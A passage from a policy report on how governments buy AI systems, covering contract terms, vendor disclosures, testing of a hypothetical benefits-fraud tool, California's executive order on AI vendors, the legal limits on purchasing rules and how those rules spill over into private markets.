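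If each provision belongs to one category, the roughly 90 fairness provisions cover at most about 90 of the 215 contracts, so more than 120 have none. This is a stronger finding than the percentage, but a state law against discrimination may bind a vendor even if the contract doesn't mention it. Contracts that copy one template also aren't independent decisions, and Utah wrote many of the agreements that other states reuse.

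Standard contract language may also provide some protection. Kim and Kesari count indemnification as standard, but a vendor manager in the Johnson study described negotiating that clause with AI companies. One of his questions was, "Will the vendor cover [the city] if we get sued for bias?" Depending on the answer, a clause that looks routine could affect a city's treatment of residents more than a general promise of fairness.

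Terms left out of a contract tend to stay out. Using a dataset that the Electronic Privacy Information Center published alongside Fergusson (2023), *Outsourced & Automated*, Kim and Kesari found that contracts lasted seven years on average. They also describe the unemployment system that Michigan bought in 2013, which wrongly accused at least 34,000 people of fraud over the next two years. Neither the contract for that system nor the ten-year, $78 million contract for its replacement had meaningful provisions for bias testing or independent audits.

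Kim and Kesari believe such clauses could have exposed the errors. That is plausible, but only if an official had ordered the audit, understood it and been willing to switch the system off. They counted what governments wrote into contracts, and there is no comparable count of how often anyone uses an audit right.

### Features that arrive after the signature

Software companies now add AI to products that governments bought years ago. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) describes how GSA acquired software for tracking the maintenance of buildings and equipment and also received a customer-service chatbot it had not asked for, which the vendor offered as an extra. GAO saw a benefit, since agencies get new capabilities faster this way than through a separate purchase, but warned that an agency without AI terms in its contract risks unexpected costs and a model that becomes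 less reliable over time.

City employees told Johnson and colleagues that some vendors would not let them decline new AI features. Six of the 19 employees worked in offices that had struggled to disable AI in software their cities depended on. One city stopped paying for Zoom because staff were uncomfortable with its AI notetaker.

Suppose the benefits agency interviews claimants over a video meeting program, under a contract it signed before the vendor offered any AI. An AI notetaker could reach a claimant's file as follows.

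| What happens | Who could review it | What that person would need |
|---|---|---|
| The agency signs a contract that lets the vendor improve the product | Contracting officer | A term requiring notice and consent before the vendor adds AI |
| The vendor announces the notetaker in an update notice | Official who manages the contract | Time to read the notices, and a rule that new AI counts as a new purchase |
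| The notetaker appears in the program's settings | IT administrator | A way to keep it off until someone has reviewed it |
| A caseworker turns it on during an interview, and the vendor's system processes the recording | Privacy office | A record of which features staff use |
| The caseworker puts the summary in the file, and a colleague relies on it to decide the claim | Chief AI Officer | An inventory of uses, since a list of products would show only a meeting program |
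| The contract comes up for extension | Contracting officer | Willingness to reopen terms that staff are used to |

The notetaker is easiest to stop in the administrator's settings, where one person can keep it off for the whole agency while the privacy office reviews it. If the vendor provides no such setting, the agency must accept the notetaker or give up the meeting program. Once caseworkers have started using it, a ban takes away a tool that saves them an hour a day, and errors may already be in the files. If a summary leaves out a claimant's explanation for a missed deadline, she could lose the benefit, and a colleague who reads only the summary would have no reason to suspect the omission.

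Neither OMB's purchasing rules nor GSA's AI clause automatically covers an old contract, so an agency may have no protection until it extends the contract.

California legislators considered a more direct check in an April 2024 draft of *Senate Bill No. 892* (2024), which would have required a state agency to authorise upgrades to an automated decision system before the vendor deployed them. The rule would probably not have covered the notetaker, because a meeting program is hardly an automated decision system. A broader rule that covered every update to every program would delay urgent security fixes. Limiting the rule to new AI functions would avoid most of that delay.

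### What a thorough test takes

To find out whether the benefits agency's fraud tool works, a buyer needs past cases with known outcomes, access to the system, and people who can interpret the results. Usually nobody has all three. *Fairness Theatre*, a 2026 study of software that warns schools which students may be struggling, describes how the purchase itself leaves these divided between vendor and school. The vendor knows the training data and what it designed the model to predict, the school knows its students and its obligations to them, and the contract does little to combine their knowledge.

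The agency's advantage is its case files, but these need care. Investigators mostly examine claims that somebody already suspected, so the files will contain far more fraud than incoming claims in general. A better test would be to fully investigate 1,000 randomly chosen incoming claims and compare the findings with the tool's scores.

Officials need some statistics to interpret the results. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 claims turn out to be fraudulent, and the vendor has promised 90% accuracy. The tool flags 18 of the 20 fraudulent claims and 98 of the 980 honest ones. It judges 900 of the 1,000 claims correctly, so the vendor has kept its promise. But 98 of the 116 flagged claims, or 84%, are honest. A tool that flagged nothing would have been 98% accurate. An official who sees only the accuracy figure cannot tell that most of the flagged claims are honest.

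The same test measures wrongful flags more precisely than it measures how well the tool catches fraud. With only 20 frauds in the sample, 18 catches are consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from about 70% to 97%. With 980 honest claims, the agency can be fairly confident that the tool wrongly flags between 8% and 12% of honest people. An agency therefore needs much less work to measure the harm to claimants than to measure the tool's success against fraud, which is relevant when a manager says that testing would cost too much.

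The agency can run this test by submitting claims to the vendor's system and recording the scores. To learn why the tool flags a certain group, the agency would usually need more, such as the training data or the list of factors behind each score. City employees said vendors withheld these most often.

### Who has the staff

GAO examined 13 AI purchases at the Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs departments and GSA, reviewing 44 contracts and agreements dated from 2018 to early 2025. It also interviewed Commerce Department officials. The 13 purchases are not a representative sample, but GAO chose Defense and Homeland Security partly because their AI purchasing was relatively mature, so less experienced agencies are unlikely to be doing better.

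Officials at all five agencies said they had too little access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers. At Veterans Affairs, the team buying a system to help decide benefits claims struggled to write criteria for choosing a vendor. Staff at the federal cybersecurity agency, who needed specialists to oversee a contractor's tool for detecting unusual network activity, reported delays. Officials at all five agencies also found it hard to decide how to test AI before and after signing a contract.

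Time pressure makes the shortage worse. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted AI to help draft plans for protecting communities from natural disasters. They could not meet their deadlines with a new contract, so they used an existing one, and its terms did not let them require the vendor to keep testing the system after the award. Veterans Affairs leaders told GAO that a conventional contract can take two years, which explains why officials are drawn to existing ones. A standing contract that already included testing rights would let officials meet deadlines without giving up those rights. GSA's AI clause should help, at least for language models.

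Buyers did better when judging prices. Army officials rejected a proposal to license AI targeting software for a new combat vehicle at around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year across the fleet. Any budget officer can see that this is expensive, but few can tell whether a stated error rate is acceptable.

Defense, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and GSA also did not systematically collect lessons from their AI purchases, because their policies did not require it. An official who learned which testing clause vendors would accept had no routine way to tell other buyers. GAO recommended that all four agencies change their policies, and they agreed.

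GAO did not measure how the federal job cuts that began in 2025 affected any of this, but they are unlikely to have helped. In March 2025 GSA closed 18F, a team of in-house technologists who had helped other agencies build and buy software. Agencies cannot quickly replace engineers who know how vendors hide error rates, though an afternoon is enough to train a contracting officer to ask about them.

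The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, may fill part of the gap. Formerly the US AI Safety Institute, it is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In March 2026 it signed an agreement with GSA to support testing on GSA's USAi platform. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes plans for guidelines for assessing systems before deployment and tools for measuring their performance afterwards. GSA expects the centre to help it choose and interpret benchmarks and to run hands-on tests in real federal work. Jennifer wanted similar help in her city, from somebody who could say whether a reported number was good.

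By June 2026 more than 25 agencies were using USAi, and GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year, according to Bordoloi (2026) in the trade publication CDO Magazine. Agencies can use the platform to test which model summarises documents best, but not how the fraud tool treats honest claimants, because USAi offers generative AI and the fraud tool is a separate product trained on benefit records. NIST officials told GAO that well-defined universal tests for AI do not yet exist because AI systems vary so much. The centre can teach agencies how to design a test, but each agency will still have to supply the cases and the staff to run it.

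### Reviews, templates and borrowed experts

State and local governments have been building their own reviews. In San José, California, the city's Digital Privacy Office rates the risk of departments' purchase requests. Low-risk requests go through quickly. For a high-risk request, the office does an impact assessment and has the vendor fill in a standard questionnaire. Cybersecurity and privacy staff review the answers before testing and monitoring begin. The office is part of the IT department and has no separate budget line, which Kim and Kesari take as evidence that other governments could run similar reviews with existing staff.

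Colorado's Office of Information Technology runs a comparable state-level assessment of all uses of generative AI, using a risk framework from NIST. The fraud tool might not count as generative AI if it only calculates a score, though the state may examine such tools in other ways.

Both reviews depend on someone telling the reviewers about the AI. San José's begins with a purchase request, so it would not by itself catch an AI feature added in an update. Staffing also limits how many high-risk systems an office can examine properly, and reviewers under pressure to clear a queue will be tempted to rate more systems as low-risk.

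San José also founded the GovAI Coalition in 2023 so that governments could share this work. By mid-2026 it had more than 3,000 members from 900 government agencies, according to Kim and Kesari, and the city council had approved its conversion into an independent nonprofit. Vendors cannot serve on its purchasing committee. The coalition publishes contract terms on incidents, monitoring and audits that a city can attach to a vendor's agreement. Most cities in the Johnson study planned to choose the terms that mattered most to them. The coalition also publishes the AI FactSheet, the questionnaire San José uses, which has 23 open questions on topics such as training data, performance and bias.

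A small city can use a shared questionnaire to ask vendors what a specialist would ask. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson et al., 2026) examines the answers in the 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted to the coalition by October 2025. Two researchers scored each FactSheet from 1 to 3 on how much it disclosed, using criteria from the Center for Democracy & Technology. The study also draws on interviews with 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies.

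Vendors did best at describing what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 earning top marks. On training data, 22 received the lowest score, with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods". Twenty-one gave no performance results, and 18 of those named a measure without giving a number. Others gave a number but no test that anyone could check, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None of the vendors that reported results had used a public dataset, so buyers could not compare products.

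Vendors had understandable reasons for being vague. The coalition publishes FactSheets in a searchable registry, where competitors can read them and customers can look for products. Several companies treated the FactSheet as advertising. "Everything's FOIAed," one vendor said, meaning that competitors could use public records law to obtain whatever it told a government. Firms that built on another company's model often did not know how that company had trained it. The coalition's reviewers mostly checked whether a FactSheet was complete and left each government to judge the answers.

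The researchers had worked with the coalition's leaders and attended its meetings, which might have made them generous, so their low scores are more credible. They advise governments to use the form to start a conversation. If a vendor claims to handle bias through "a mandatory human review process," for example, the buyer can ask who does the reviewing and for how long. They also recommend that the coalition not certify products based on FactSheets alone.

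Kim and Kesari want to go further and make a completed fact sheet a condition of every award and renewal. This would at least end the blank answers, and a state could let vendors submit sensitive details in confidence. But a vendor could still fill in a required box with "high accuracy". Another of their proposals, "no test, no renewal", would do more good, as long as the agency chooses the test cases. The benefits agency would learn more from testing a system on 1,000 of its own claims than from any form.

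Governments can also borrow expertise. In June 2026 the California Council on Science and Technology, a nonprofit that advises the state, placed a specialist in the Department of Technology, which compiles California's list of high-risk systems. *CCST Launches California AI Science Residency Program on Frontier AI Safety* (Friedrich, 2026) describes his subject as the safety of the most advanced AI models. Judging whether a benefits department's fraud score is fair is a different job, but colleagues who buy software could still ask him about a vendor's test results, and the department should not discourage them.

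The council placed a second adviser at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services to help it assess AI risks and serious safety incidents. He came from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems. Regulators draw on the same small pool of specialists and seem to be short of them too, since the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, has a combined post for AI, technology and data.

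## How far purchasing rules reach beyond government

A purchasing rule binds the companies that sell to a government, and normally only for what they sell to it. If a benefits agency's contract for a fraud-detection tool requires a test on 1,000 claims every quarter, the vendor must cooperate. An insurer that buys the same tool doesn't get the test unless it negotiates for one, and a vendor that never sells to government can ignore the rule.

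President Trump's 2025 order on neutral language models applies only to what agencies buy. In it, he wrote that the federal government should be hesitant to regulate how models work in the private market. A vendor can therefore sell agencies a neutral chatbot and sell chatbots of any kind to everyone else.

Congress can set a wider condition. Under section 889 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019, federal agencies may not sign contracts with a company that uses certain Chinese telecoms equipment, including Huawei's, as a substantial part of its systems. The ban covers even offices that do no federal work, and GSA's AI clause has no comparable provision.

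Even a rule limited to the government's own purchases can affect others. A main contractor may have to impose it on suppliers, a vendor may find it easier to treat all its customers alike, and other governments may copy the wording or buy through the same contract.

### Suppliers

Flow-down terms apply a rule to more companies, but only in their work for the government. The terms in GSA's AI clause, for instance, cover subcontractors that handle government data. A developer that hosts the model behind the benefits agency's chatbot may not train on claimants' questions without consent, but it may still train on questions from an insurer's customers if the insurer's contract allows it.

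Conditions on a company's whole business are harder to pass down to suppliers. When officials turned section 889 into a contract clause, they made contractors pass on the ban on supplying the equipment but not the ban on using it, presumably because a contractor can search its own offices for Huawei routers but would struggle to search those of several hundred suppliers. An integrator would similarly struggle to vouch for everything a model developer does for its other customers.

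### One standard for every customer

A vendor can meet a government's rule by changing its product for everyone or by keeping a separate government version. Suppose changing the product costs $2 million a year and keeping a separate version costs $5 million. The vendor will change the product for everyone, and private customers will get the change whether they want it or not. If the change would also drive away $20 million of private business, the vendor will build the separate version. But if its government sales are worth less than the $5 million that version costs, it will probably stop selling to the government.

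Anu Bradford described a similar choice in *The Brussels Effect* (2020), her book on why companies follow European Union rules worldwide. She argued that they do so when splitting their production between markets is impractical or too expensive. But a company that turns down a purchasing rule loses only one customer, whereas ignoring a European law can lose it the whole European market.

AI products are also fairly easy to split into separate versions. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered versions for government users, and a vendor can change how a chatbot answers one customer by adjusting its instructions and settings. How far a contract term spreads therefore depends on how much work it takes to comply.

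| Contract term | Work needed to comply | Can the vendor confine it to government? |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral answers | Mostly instructions and settings for each customer | Yes, unless the vendor has to retrain the model |
| No training on customer data | Separate handling of each customer's data | Yes, though many vendors already promise it to businesses |
| Old and new models side by side for 30 days | Keeping the old model running | Partly, since an old model that is still running can serve other customers too |
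| Documents on the model and its tests | Writing them once | Yes, but sharing them costs almost nothing |
| Safeguards against sexual images of children | Filtering training data, testing refusals | Hardly, and few vendors would want to |

An insurer can already look up a fraud tool's FactSheet in the GovAI Coalition's registry, but many of the answers in the registry are too vague to help.

### Governments that join or copy a contract

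Cooperative purchasing spreads contract terms more directly, because one government buys under terms that another negotiated. A 2002 law lets state and local governments buy IT through the GSA Schedule. Those orders generally take on the Schedule contract's terms, so a county that buys a chatbot this way would presumably get much of GSA's AI clause. It is less clear how the county would use rights written for federal officials, such as the power to suspend a model.

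In the states' own cooperative contracts, each state that joins the lead state's agreement signs an addendum, where it can change terms or add its own, including any good AI terms it has. A state without AI terms gets whatever the lead state obtained.

California offers its contracts to its cities and counties. Under a deal with Anthropic that the governor's office announced in June 2026, state agencies and local governments can buy Claude at half price, with free training and technical help. They order through a set of statewide contracts for office AI tools.

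Counties can buy at the prices in California's SITeS contracts without going through the state's risk check. Departments under the governor must complete a risk assessment before they buy from these contracts, according to the California Department of Technology's *New Statewide Integrated Technology IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contract Process*. They keep the form on file for low-risk uses, but for moderate and high-risk uses they send the assessment to the technology department and wait for a review. Cities and counties are only "encouraged" to do their own assessments.

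The state designed these contracts for low-risk office work, so the lighter treatment is reasonable for drafting letters. But a county caseworker could use the same Claude account to rank benefit applications, and the contract process would not alert anyone at the state. The technology department could ask counties to submit one page of the facts it would need to spot such a use, a small requirement in return for a 50% discount.

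Governments also copy contract wording without sharing a contract, as members of the GovAI Coalition do with its templates. A government that copies a term must still negotiate with its own vendor to get it accepted. A town of 20,000 people can copy a clause on audits, but a large vendor may refuse to sign it.

### California's order on AI vendors

California has made the most ambitious claim for purchasing as a way to influence the AI industry. On March 30, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-5-26*, which describes public procurement as "one of the most powerful tools available to governments to shape market behavior". Newsom gave the Department of General Services and the Department of Technology 120 days to recommend new certifications for companies that want state business. In a certification, a company would attest to its policies and safeguards, and explain them, on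 three subjects:

- illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material and intimate images that people did not consent to share
- models that display harmful bias, or that lack the governance to reduce it
- violations of civil rights and liberties, including free speech, voting, human autonomy, and protections against unlawful discrimination, detention and surveillance

The Government Operations Agency, which oversees both departments, had the same deadline to recommend ways to keep the state from contracting with companies that courts have found unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. Newsom also asked the state's chief information security officer to review federal decisions to exclude AI suppliers.

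The rest of the order mostly promotes the state's own use of AI. Within 120 days, officials were to give employees access to vetted tools, expand training, update the state's digital strategy, build a pilot service organised around life events such as finding a job, and publish a toolkit for collecting less personal data. They were also to issue guidance on watermarking AI-generated images and video.

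California had rules for AI vendors before the order. The California Department of General Services' *Updated Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Procurement Requirements* (2025) describes how the state moved its generative AI language into its general contract terms. Bidders must disclose in writing whether they will supply generative AI or use it to do the work. The certifications would add a description of the company's safeguards.

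#### What the order does and what people have said it does

Newsom asked for recommendations on certifications that "may be incorporated" into state contracting. He imposed no requirements on vendors, and he limited the departments to certifications consistent with existing purchasing law. *Executive Order N-5-26*, a summary by the law firm Akin, adds that agencies do not have to re-evaluate existing contracts.

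Many descriptions of California's executive order on procurement go further. The title of law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *California Issues Executive Order on Procurement* (2026) includes the words "Imposing New AI-Related Certification and Compliance Requirements". *Executive Orders Related to IT*, a list by the state's technology department, says the order requires the department to develop vendor certifications, and misdates the order by ten days. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order’s Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* (2026) presents purchasing as the governor's way around stalled regulation.

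Baker Botts' *California Publishes Executive Order on AI* (2026) accepts that the order is not enforceable by itself, but predicts that the agencies' later actions "will bind companies operating GenAI within the state". That prediction is too broad, because even the finished certifications would apply only to companies seeking state contracts. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) more accurately calls the order "legally modest in its ambition".

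Lawyers have also made predictions that depend on what the departments recommend. Morgan Lewis' *California Executive Order Expands AI Oversight Through State Procurement* (2026) tells contractors to expect AI certifications as a standard part of state purchases. Alston & Bird thinks the certifications could influence commercial contracts generally, and The Government Contractor (2026), a legal newsletter, foresees effects on companies' AI policies nationally or even globally. These forecasts are most plausible for company-wide policies, such as a ban on generating sexual images of real people, since companies will rarely write a separate one for California. The forecasts may also come partly true in advance if enough lawyers advise their clients to prepare.

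An attestation is easy to give. A large developer that already publishes a usage policy could probably adapt it for this purpose in an afternoon. A vendor that knowingly lied to win state business could face a claim under California's False Claims Act. But it is much easier to prove that a company lied about having a policy on bias than to prove that the policy failed.

In *California's AI Executive Order Is a Good Start*, Daniel Kim, who directed the Department of General Services under two governors, compares a certificate that a tool is unbiased to a carmaker's promise that drivers won't crash, because bias often appears only after a department has configured the tool and started using it. He would have the state and vendor test each system together on representative data before launch and write measurable baselines into the contract. He would also have them audit the system regularly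 after launch, which the order does not mention.

His proposals would help claimants more than an attestation would, but they would have less effect outside government. An insurer would learn little about its own customers from a test on the benefits agency's claims.

#### What the departments had delivered

The 120 days ended on July 28, 2026. By early December, several of the order's smaller tasks had visible results, but the departments had published no recommendations on certifications.

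| What Newsom asked for | What was public by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Recommendations on vendor certifications | Nothing |
| Vetted AI tools for state employees | Claude at half price from June 29; the state's own assistant, Poppy, available statewide from July 1 |
| A pilot service organised by life event | AskCA, opened to volunteer testers on September 9 |
| A toolkit for collecting less personal data | A guide on the Office of Data and Innovation's website |

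It is unclear how much of this Newsom's 2023 order on AI caused. The California Department of Technology's *Poppy* (2026) credits the assistant to that order, but the department traces its statewide contracts to a 2025 order on efficiency. The governor's office says AskCA grew out of the response to the January 2025 Los Angeles wildfires. The California Office of Data and Innovation's *Data minimization and privacy toolkit* does not mention the 2023 order.

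The departments may have sent Governor Newsom recommendations privately, since he did not tell them to publish anything. But when he signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on September 18, he listed the March order among his achievements and did not mention any certifications.

That September order led to a much faster public result. Newsom gave the Government Operations Agency until November 16 to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws, and his office released the recommendations two days after the deadline with *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They include baseline standards for all AI developers, independent testing and authority for the state to order a shutdown in an emergency. Despite what the March order implied about the state's purchasing power, California is proposing legislation to reach the whole industry.

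California agreed on a price with Anthropic, a major vendor, a month before the certifications were due and before it had decided what vendors should attest to. Because the order does not change existing contracts, the state may not be able to add a certification to that agreement until it is renewed.

### Legal limits on federal buyers

Presidents who want to set contract terms without a new statute usually rely on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, which allows them to make policies for an economical and efficient purchasing system. Courts have disagreed about how far that power extends.

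In 1978 President Carter asked companies to limit their pay and price increases voluntarily to slow inflation, and ordered agencies to deny contracts worth more than $5 million to companies that did not comply. Unions sued, and in *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979) the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the order. The judges required a close connection between the condition and economy or efficiency, and found one because smaller pay and price increases across a company would probably reduce what the government paid it. They warned that they were not giving the president "a blank check", but the condition they accepted covered a contractor's entire business.

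President Biden tested the limit of purchasing rules in September 2021, when he ordered federal contractors to have their workers vaccinated against COVID-19. Federal contractors employ about a fifth of American workers. The government argued that vaccinated workers would miss fewer days and finish contracts on time. Appeals courts for the Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits kept the mandate blocked for the states and companies before them, reasoning that a power over purchasing did not cover a public health measure for contractors' employees. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in April 2023. Biden ended the mandate the next month, and the Ninth Circuit later withdrew its decision because the dispute was over, so the Supreme Court never settled the question. Appeals courts also split over Biden's $15 minimum wage for contractors, which the Fifth and Tenth Circuits upheld and the Ninth rejected.

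Most of GSA's AI clause would pass either version of the test. An agency saves money if it can test a model before paying for it, and Congress separately told OMB to protect privacy and government data in AI contracts. The neutrality term is more debatable, but GSA can argue that an inaccurate or slanted chatbot is a worse product. The term covers only the product that agencies buy, so it is more like a specification than like the vaccine mandate.

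A rule requiring vendors to make all their models neutral for every customer would be far riskier and would also raise First Amendment problems. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court held that Congress could decide which speech to pay for, but could not use the money to control what the groups said outside the funded programme.

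### Legal limits on state buyers

States face a further limit because federal law can override theirs. Courts generally let a state make choices as a customer even where federal law would forbid it to regulate, so they have to decide whether the state is really acting as a customer.

Wisconsin refused to buy from companies that had broken federal labour law three times in five years, and in *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986) the Supreme Court unanimously struck the policy down. The state was trying to punish violations of a law that Congress had left to a federal agency to enforce, and the companies' labour records had no particular connection to the goods Wisconsin was buying.

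Massachusetts won the *Boston Harbor* case in 1993. A state authority cleaning up the harbour under a court order needed ten years of work without strikes, so it required every contractor to accept a labour agreement covering the project. The Supreme Court upheld the requirement, again unanimously, because a private developer might have made the same demand and because the condition applied to one job.

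The closest precedent for AI may be a dispute over vehicles in southern California. The federal Clean Air Act bars states from setting most emission standards for new cars and trucks, but the region's air quality agency required public fleets to buy cleaner vehicles. In 2007 the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal courts in California, allowed the rules as they applied to state and local governments' own purchases, but the agency could not use that reasoning for private fleets.

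The planned certifications fall somewhere between these cases. Any careful buyer would ask how a vendor prevents bias in the tool it is selling, but asking how the vendor stops its other customers from misusing its technology looks more like regulation. Newsom's wording is broad enough to cover both questions, and his statement about shaping market behaviour would support an argument that the state was regulating. The recommendations on companies that have lost privacy or civil liberties cases come closest to Wisconsin's policy, since they too would deny contracts because of past violations.

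But *Gould* can be used against a state's purchasing rule only where a federal law overrides that rule. Congress had taken over the regulation of most labour relations, but it has left states considerable room to regulate privacy and civil rights. The website State of AI calls the authority behind the order "settled". That is about right for terms on what California buys, but too confident for terms on a company's conduct elsewhere.

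The White House has so far proposed leaving state purchasing alone. In December 2025, Trump ordered his advisers to draft a federal law overriding many state AI laws, but told them to exempt the states' own purchase and use of AI. The framework that the White House published on March 20, 2026 kept that exception, but it is only a proposal to Congress and has no legal force. Congress does not appear to have passed an override by September, when Newsom was still complaining of "inaction by Congress" while signing two more AI laws, one on organisations that verify AI systems and one on AI auditors.

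If Congress passed the framework, it could override California's AI safety laws but leave the state's purchasing terms in place. That would give state officials good reason to put as much policy as possible into contracts, and AI companies good reason to challenge those contracts by citing *Gould*.

### What one contract is worth to a vendor

Whether a vendor will change its business for a government depends partly on how much the government spends. Anthropic, for example, signed a Pentagon agreement in 2025 worth up to $200 million over two years, an average of up to $100 million a year. Its revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $17 billion in the same quarter of 2026, according to its November 2026 securities filing.

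| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in the quarter | $1.4 billion | $17 billion |
| The same rate over a year | $5.6 billion | $68 billion |
| $100 million as a share of that | 1.8% | 0.15% |
| Cost of a rule that loses the company 0.5% of its revenue | $28 million | $340 million |

Each percentage is roughly the share of its other revenue the company could lose before giving up the contract became cheaper. If the Pentagon had demanded a change to Claude for all customers, and Anthropic had lost 0.5% of its revenue as a result, the company would have lost $28 million in 2025 to keep $100 million. A year later it would have lost $340 million to keep the same contract, so it would have done better to refuse or build a separate version.

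The real share was probably lower, because the calculation uses the agreement's ceiling, which actual spending may not reach. But the calculation also leaves out Anthropic's other government customers, and the federal government as a whole has more leverage than one agreement suggests. Winning defence work may also reassure banks and hospitals about a company's security. Managers may value government business for reasons beyond this year's revenue, such as influence over policy.

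California's purchases are probably smaller still. If 200,000 state employees each had a $20 monthly subscription, the state would pay $48 million a year, or 0.07% of Anthropic's annualised revenue. During its pilot, Poppy had about 2,700 users.

Purchasing rules have the most power over smaller, specialised vendors that sell tools for policing, benefits and public schools. If a company sells $40 million of benefit-fraud software a year, $30 million of it to public agencies, a standard term in government contracts will determine how it builds its product. But these vendors have few private customers, so the gains would go mainly to other governments.

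### Evidence from older purchasing rules

Economists have found that some earlier purchasing rules changed private markets. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (2014), Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel examined California cities that required new municipal buildings to meet LEED, a private rating system for green construction. More private developers adopted LEED in these cities than in similar ones, and more local building professionals became accredited in it. City contracts gave architects and builders a reason to learn the standard, and private developers could then hire people who knew it.

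LEED was already a published standard with its own certifiers, and AI has no standard as well established. The effect on expertise may carry over to AI better than the effect on the product. If state agencies routinely paid for outside tests of their AI, they would create work for auditors, whom private companies could then hire. California's new registry of AI auditors would make them easier to find. Local builders depended more on city contracts than leading AI developers depend on any government, so the study is a better guide to the likely effects on auditors and small vendors than on Anthropic or OpenAI.

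A 1965 rule required federal contractors to take steps to recruit and promote minority workers. Conrad Miller's *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (2017) followed workplaces covered by the rule. Five years after a workplace first came under it, the Black share of its staff had risen by an average of 0.8 percentage points. The share kept rising at a similar pace after the rule no longer covered the workplace. Miller thinks this happened partly because employers had found better ways to screen applicants and kept using them.

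A vendor that builds a testing team to satisfy GSA might likewise keep it after the contract ends. But the affirmative action rule covered contractors' workforces broadly, and the Labor Department could investigate the contractors. GSA's clause covers one product at a time, and nobody yet knows how often GSA will use its testing rights.

Spillovers can also harm private buyers. Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, based what it paid for a drug on the average private price, so manufacturers with many Medicaid patients had an incentive to charge everyone else more. In *The Distortionary Effects of Government Procurement* (2006), Mark Duggan and Fiona Scott Morton found that among the 200 best-selling drugs, when Medicaid's share of a drug's sales was 10 percentage points higher, the drug's average price was 7% to 10% higher.

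GSA's percentage discounts on AI could create the same incentive, since a vendor can raise its list price before taking half off. But at Anthropic's 0.15% government share, the Medicaid estimate would imply a price rise of no more than about 0.15%. The extrapolation is crude, but it suggests that the government buys too little from the largest AI companies for its discounts to hurt their private customers much, or for its rules to help them much.

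A small government order can sometimes matter by showing that a product works. GSA bought about 5,000 Ford Tempos with driver's airbags for its 1985 fleet, equal to about 0.05% of the roughly 11 million cars Americans were buying each year. The order gave Ford a guaranteed customer and gave regulators evidence from real roads. But the Transportation Department had already ordered carmakers to phase in automatic crash protection, so it is impossible to say how much GSA's order contributed to the spread of airbags.

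Researchers could measure the effect for AI fairly soon, because most vendors publish their commercial terms. They could check whether companies that sell through GSA began offering private customers a 30-day window for comparing models after GSA's clause became mandatory, and whether similar companies that don't sell to the government did the same.

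## What happens when buyer and vendor disagree about use

Suppose the benefits agency buys a chatbot to answer claimants' questions, then starts using it to rank claimants by how suspicious they look. The vendor's terms forbid this, and the vendor objects. The vendor's options depend on the kind of agreement it signed, but under most agreements the agency can keep ranking claimants while they argue.

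### Remedies under two kinds of agreement

If a vendor breaches a FAR contract, the contracting officer normally sends a cure notice, which gives the vendor at least ten days to fix the problem. GSA's AI clause also lets the agency stop using the product in the meantime. If the vendor doesn't fix the problem, the officer can end the contract and claim damages. The government can also end a contract when the vendor has done nothing wrong. It then pays for the work done and the costs of stopping, but not for the profit the vendor expected.

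An agency can debar a company for fraud or seriously bad performance. Debarment keeps the company out of new federal contracts, usually for up to three years. The company gets the reasons in writing and a chance to answer them before the decision becomes final. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), officials may debar a company to protect the government but not to punish it.

A vendor can do much less when the agency is at fault. Under the Contract Disputes Act of 1978, it files a claim with the contracting officer, who works for the agency it is complaining about. It can then appeal to a board of contract appeals or the U.S. Court of Federal Claims. Tillipman explains in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that the vendor typically has to keep working during the dispute and that the remedy is usually money. If the chatbot's vendor won $200,000 after two years, the agency would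 still have used the chatbot to rank claimants for those two years. A vendor with the right to withdraw its product could end the misuse sooner, but claimants with ordinary questions would lose the chatbot too.

Other transaction agreements, which the Pentagon uses for many prototypes, have no such standard procedure.

| | FAR contract | Other transaction agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the terms | FAR clauses, plus whatever the parties add | Whatever the parties negotiate |
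| Ending it | The government may end it at any time and pay for work done | Depends on the agreement |
| Work during a dispute | The vendor normally continues | Depends on the agreement |
| Claim for money | Contracting officer first, then a board or court | Outside the Contract Disputes Act, though the parties may copy its procedure |

If the agency buys through an integrator, the model's developer may have no agreement with the government. Its rights then come from its commercial contract with the integrator, which the agency's officials may never have read.

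The people a system judges are not parties to these agreements. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), drug companies had agreed with the government to limit the prices they charged clinics and hospitals serving poor patients. The Supreme Court ruled that those clinics and hospitals could not sue the companies for breaking the agreements. A claimant who objected to the chatbot's ranking probably could not sue under the contract either, though she could still appeal under benefits law or bring a constitutional claim.

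### From a prototype agreement to an ultimatum

The largest dispute of this kind so far began with a product the Pentagon liked. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, issued in August 2026 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the dispute's history, much of which is undisputed.

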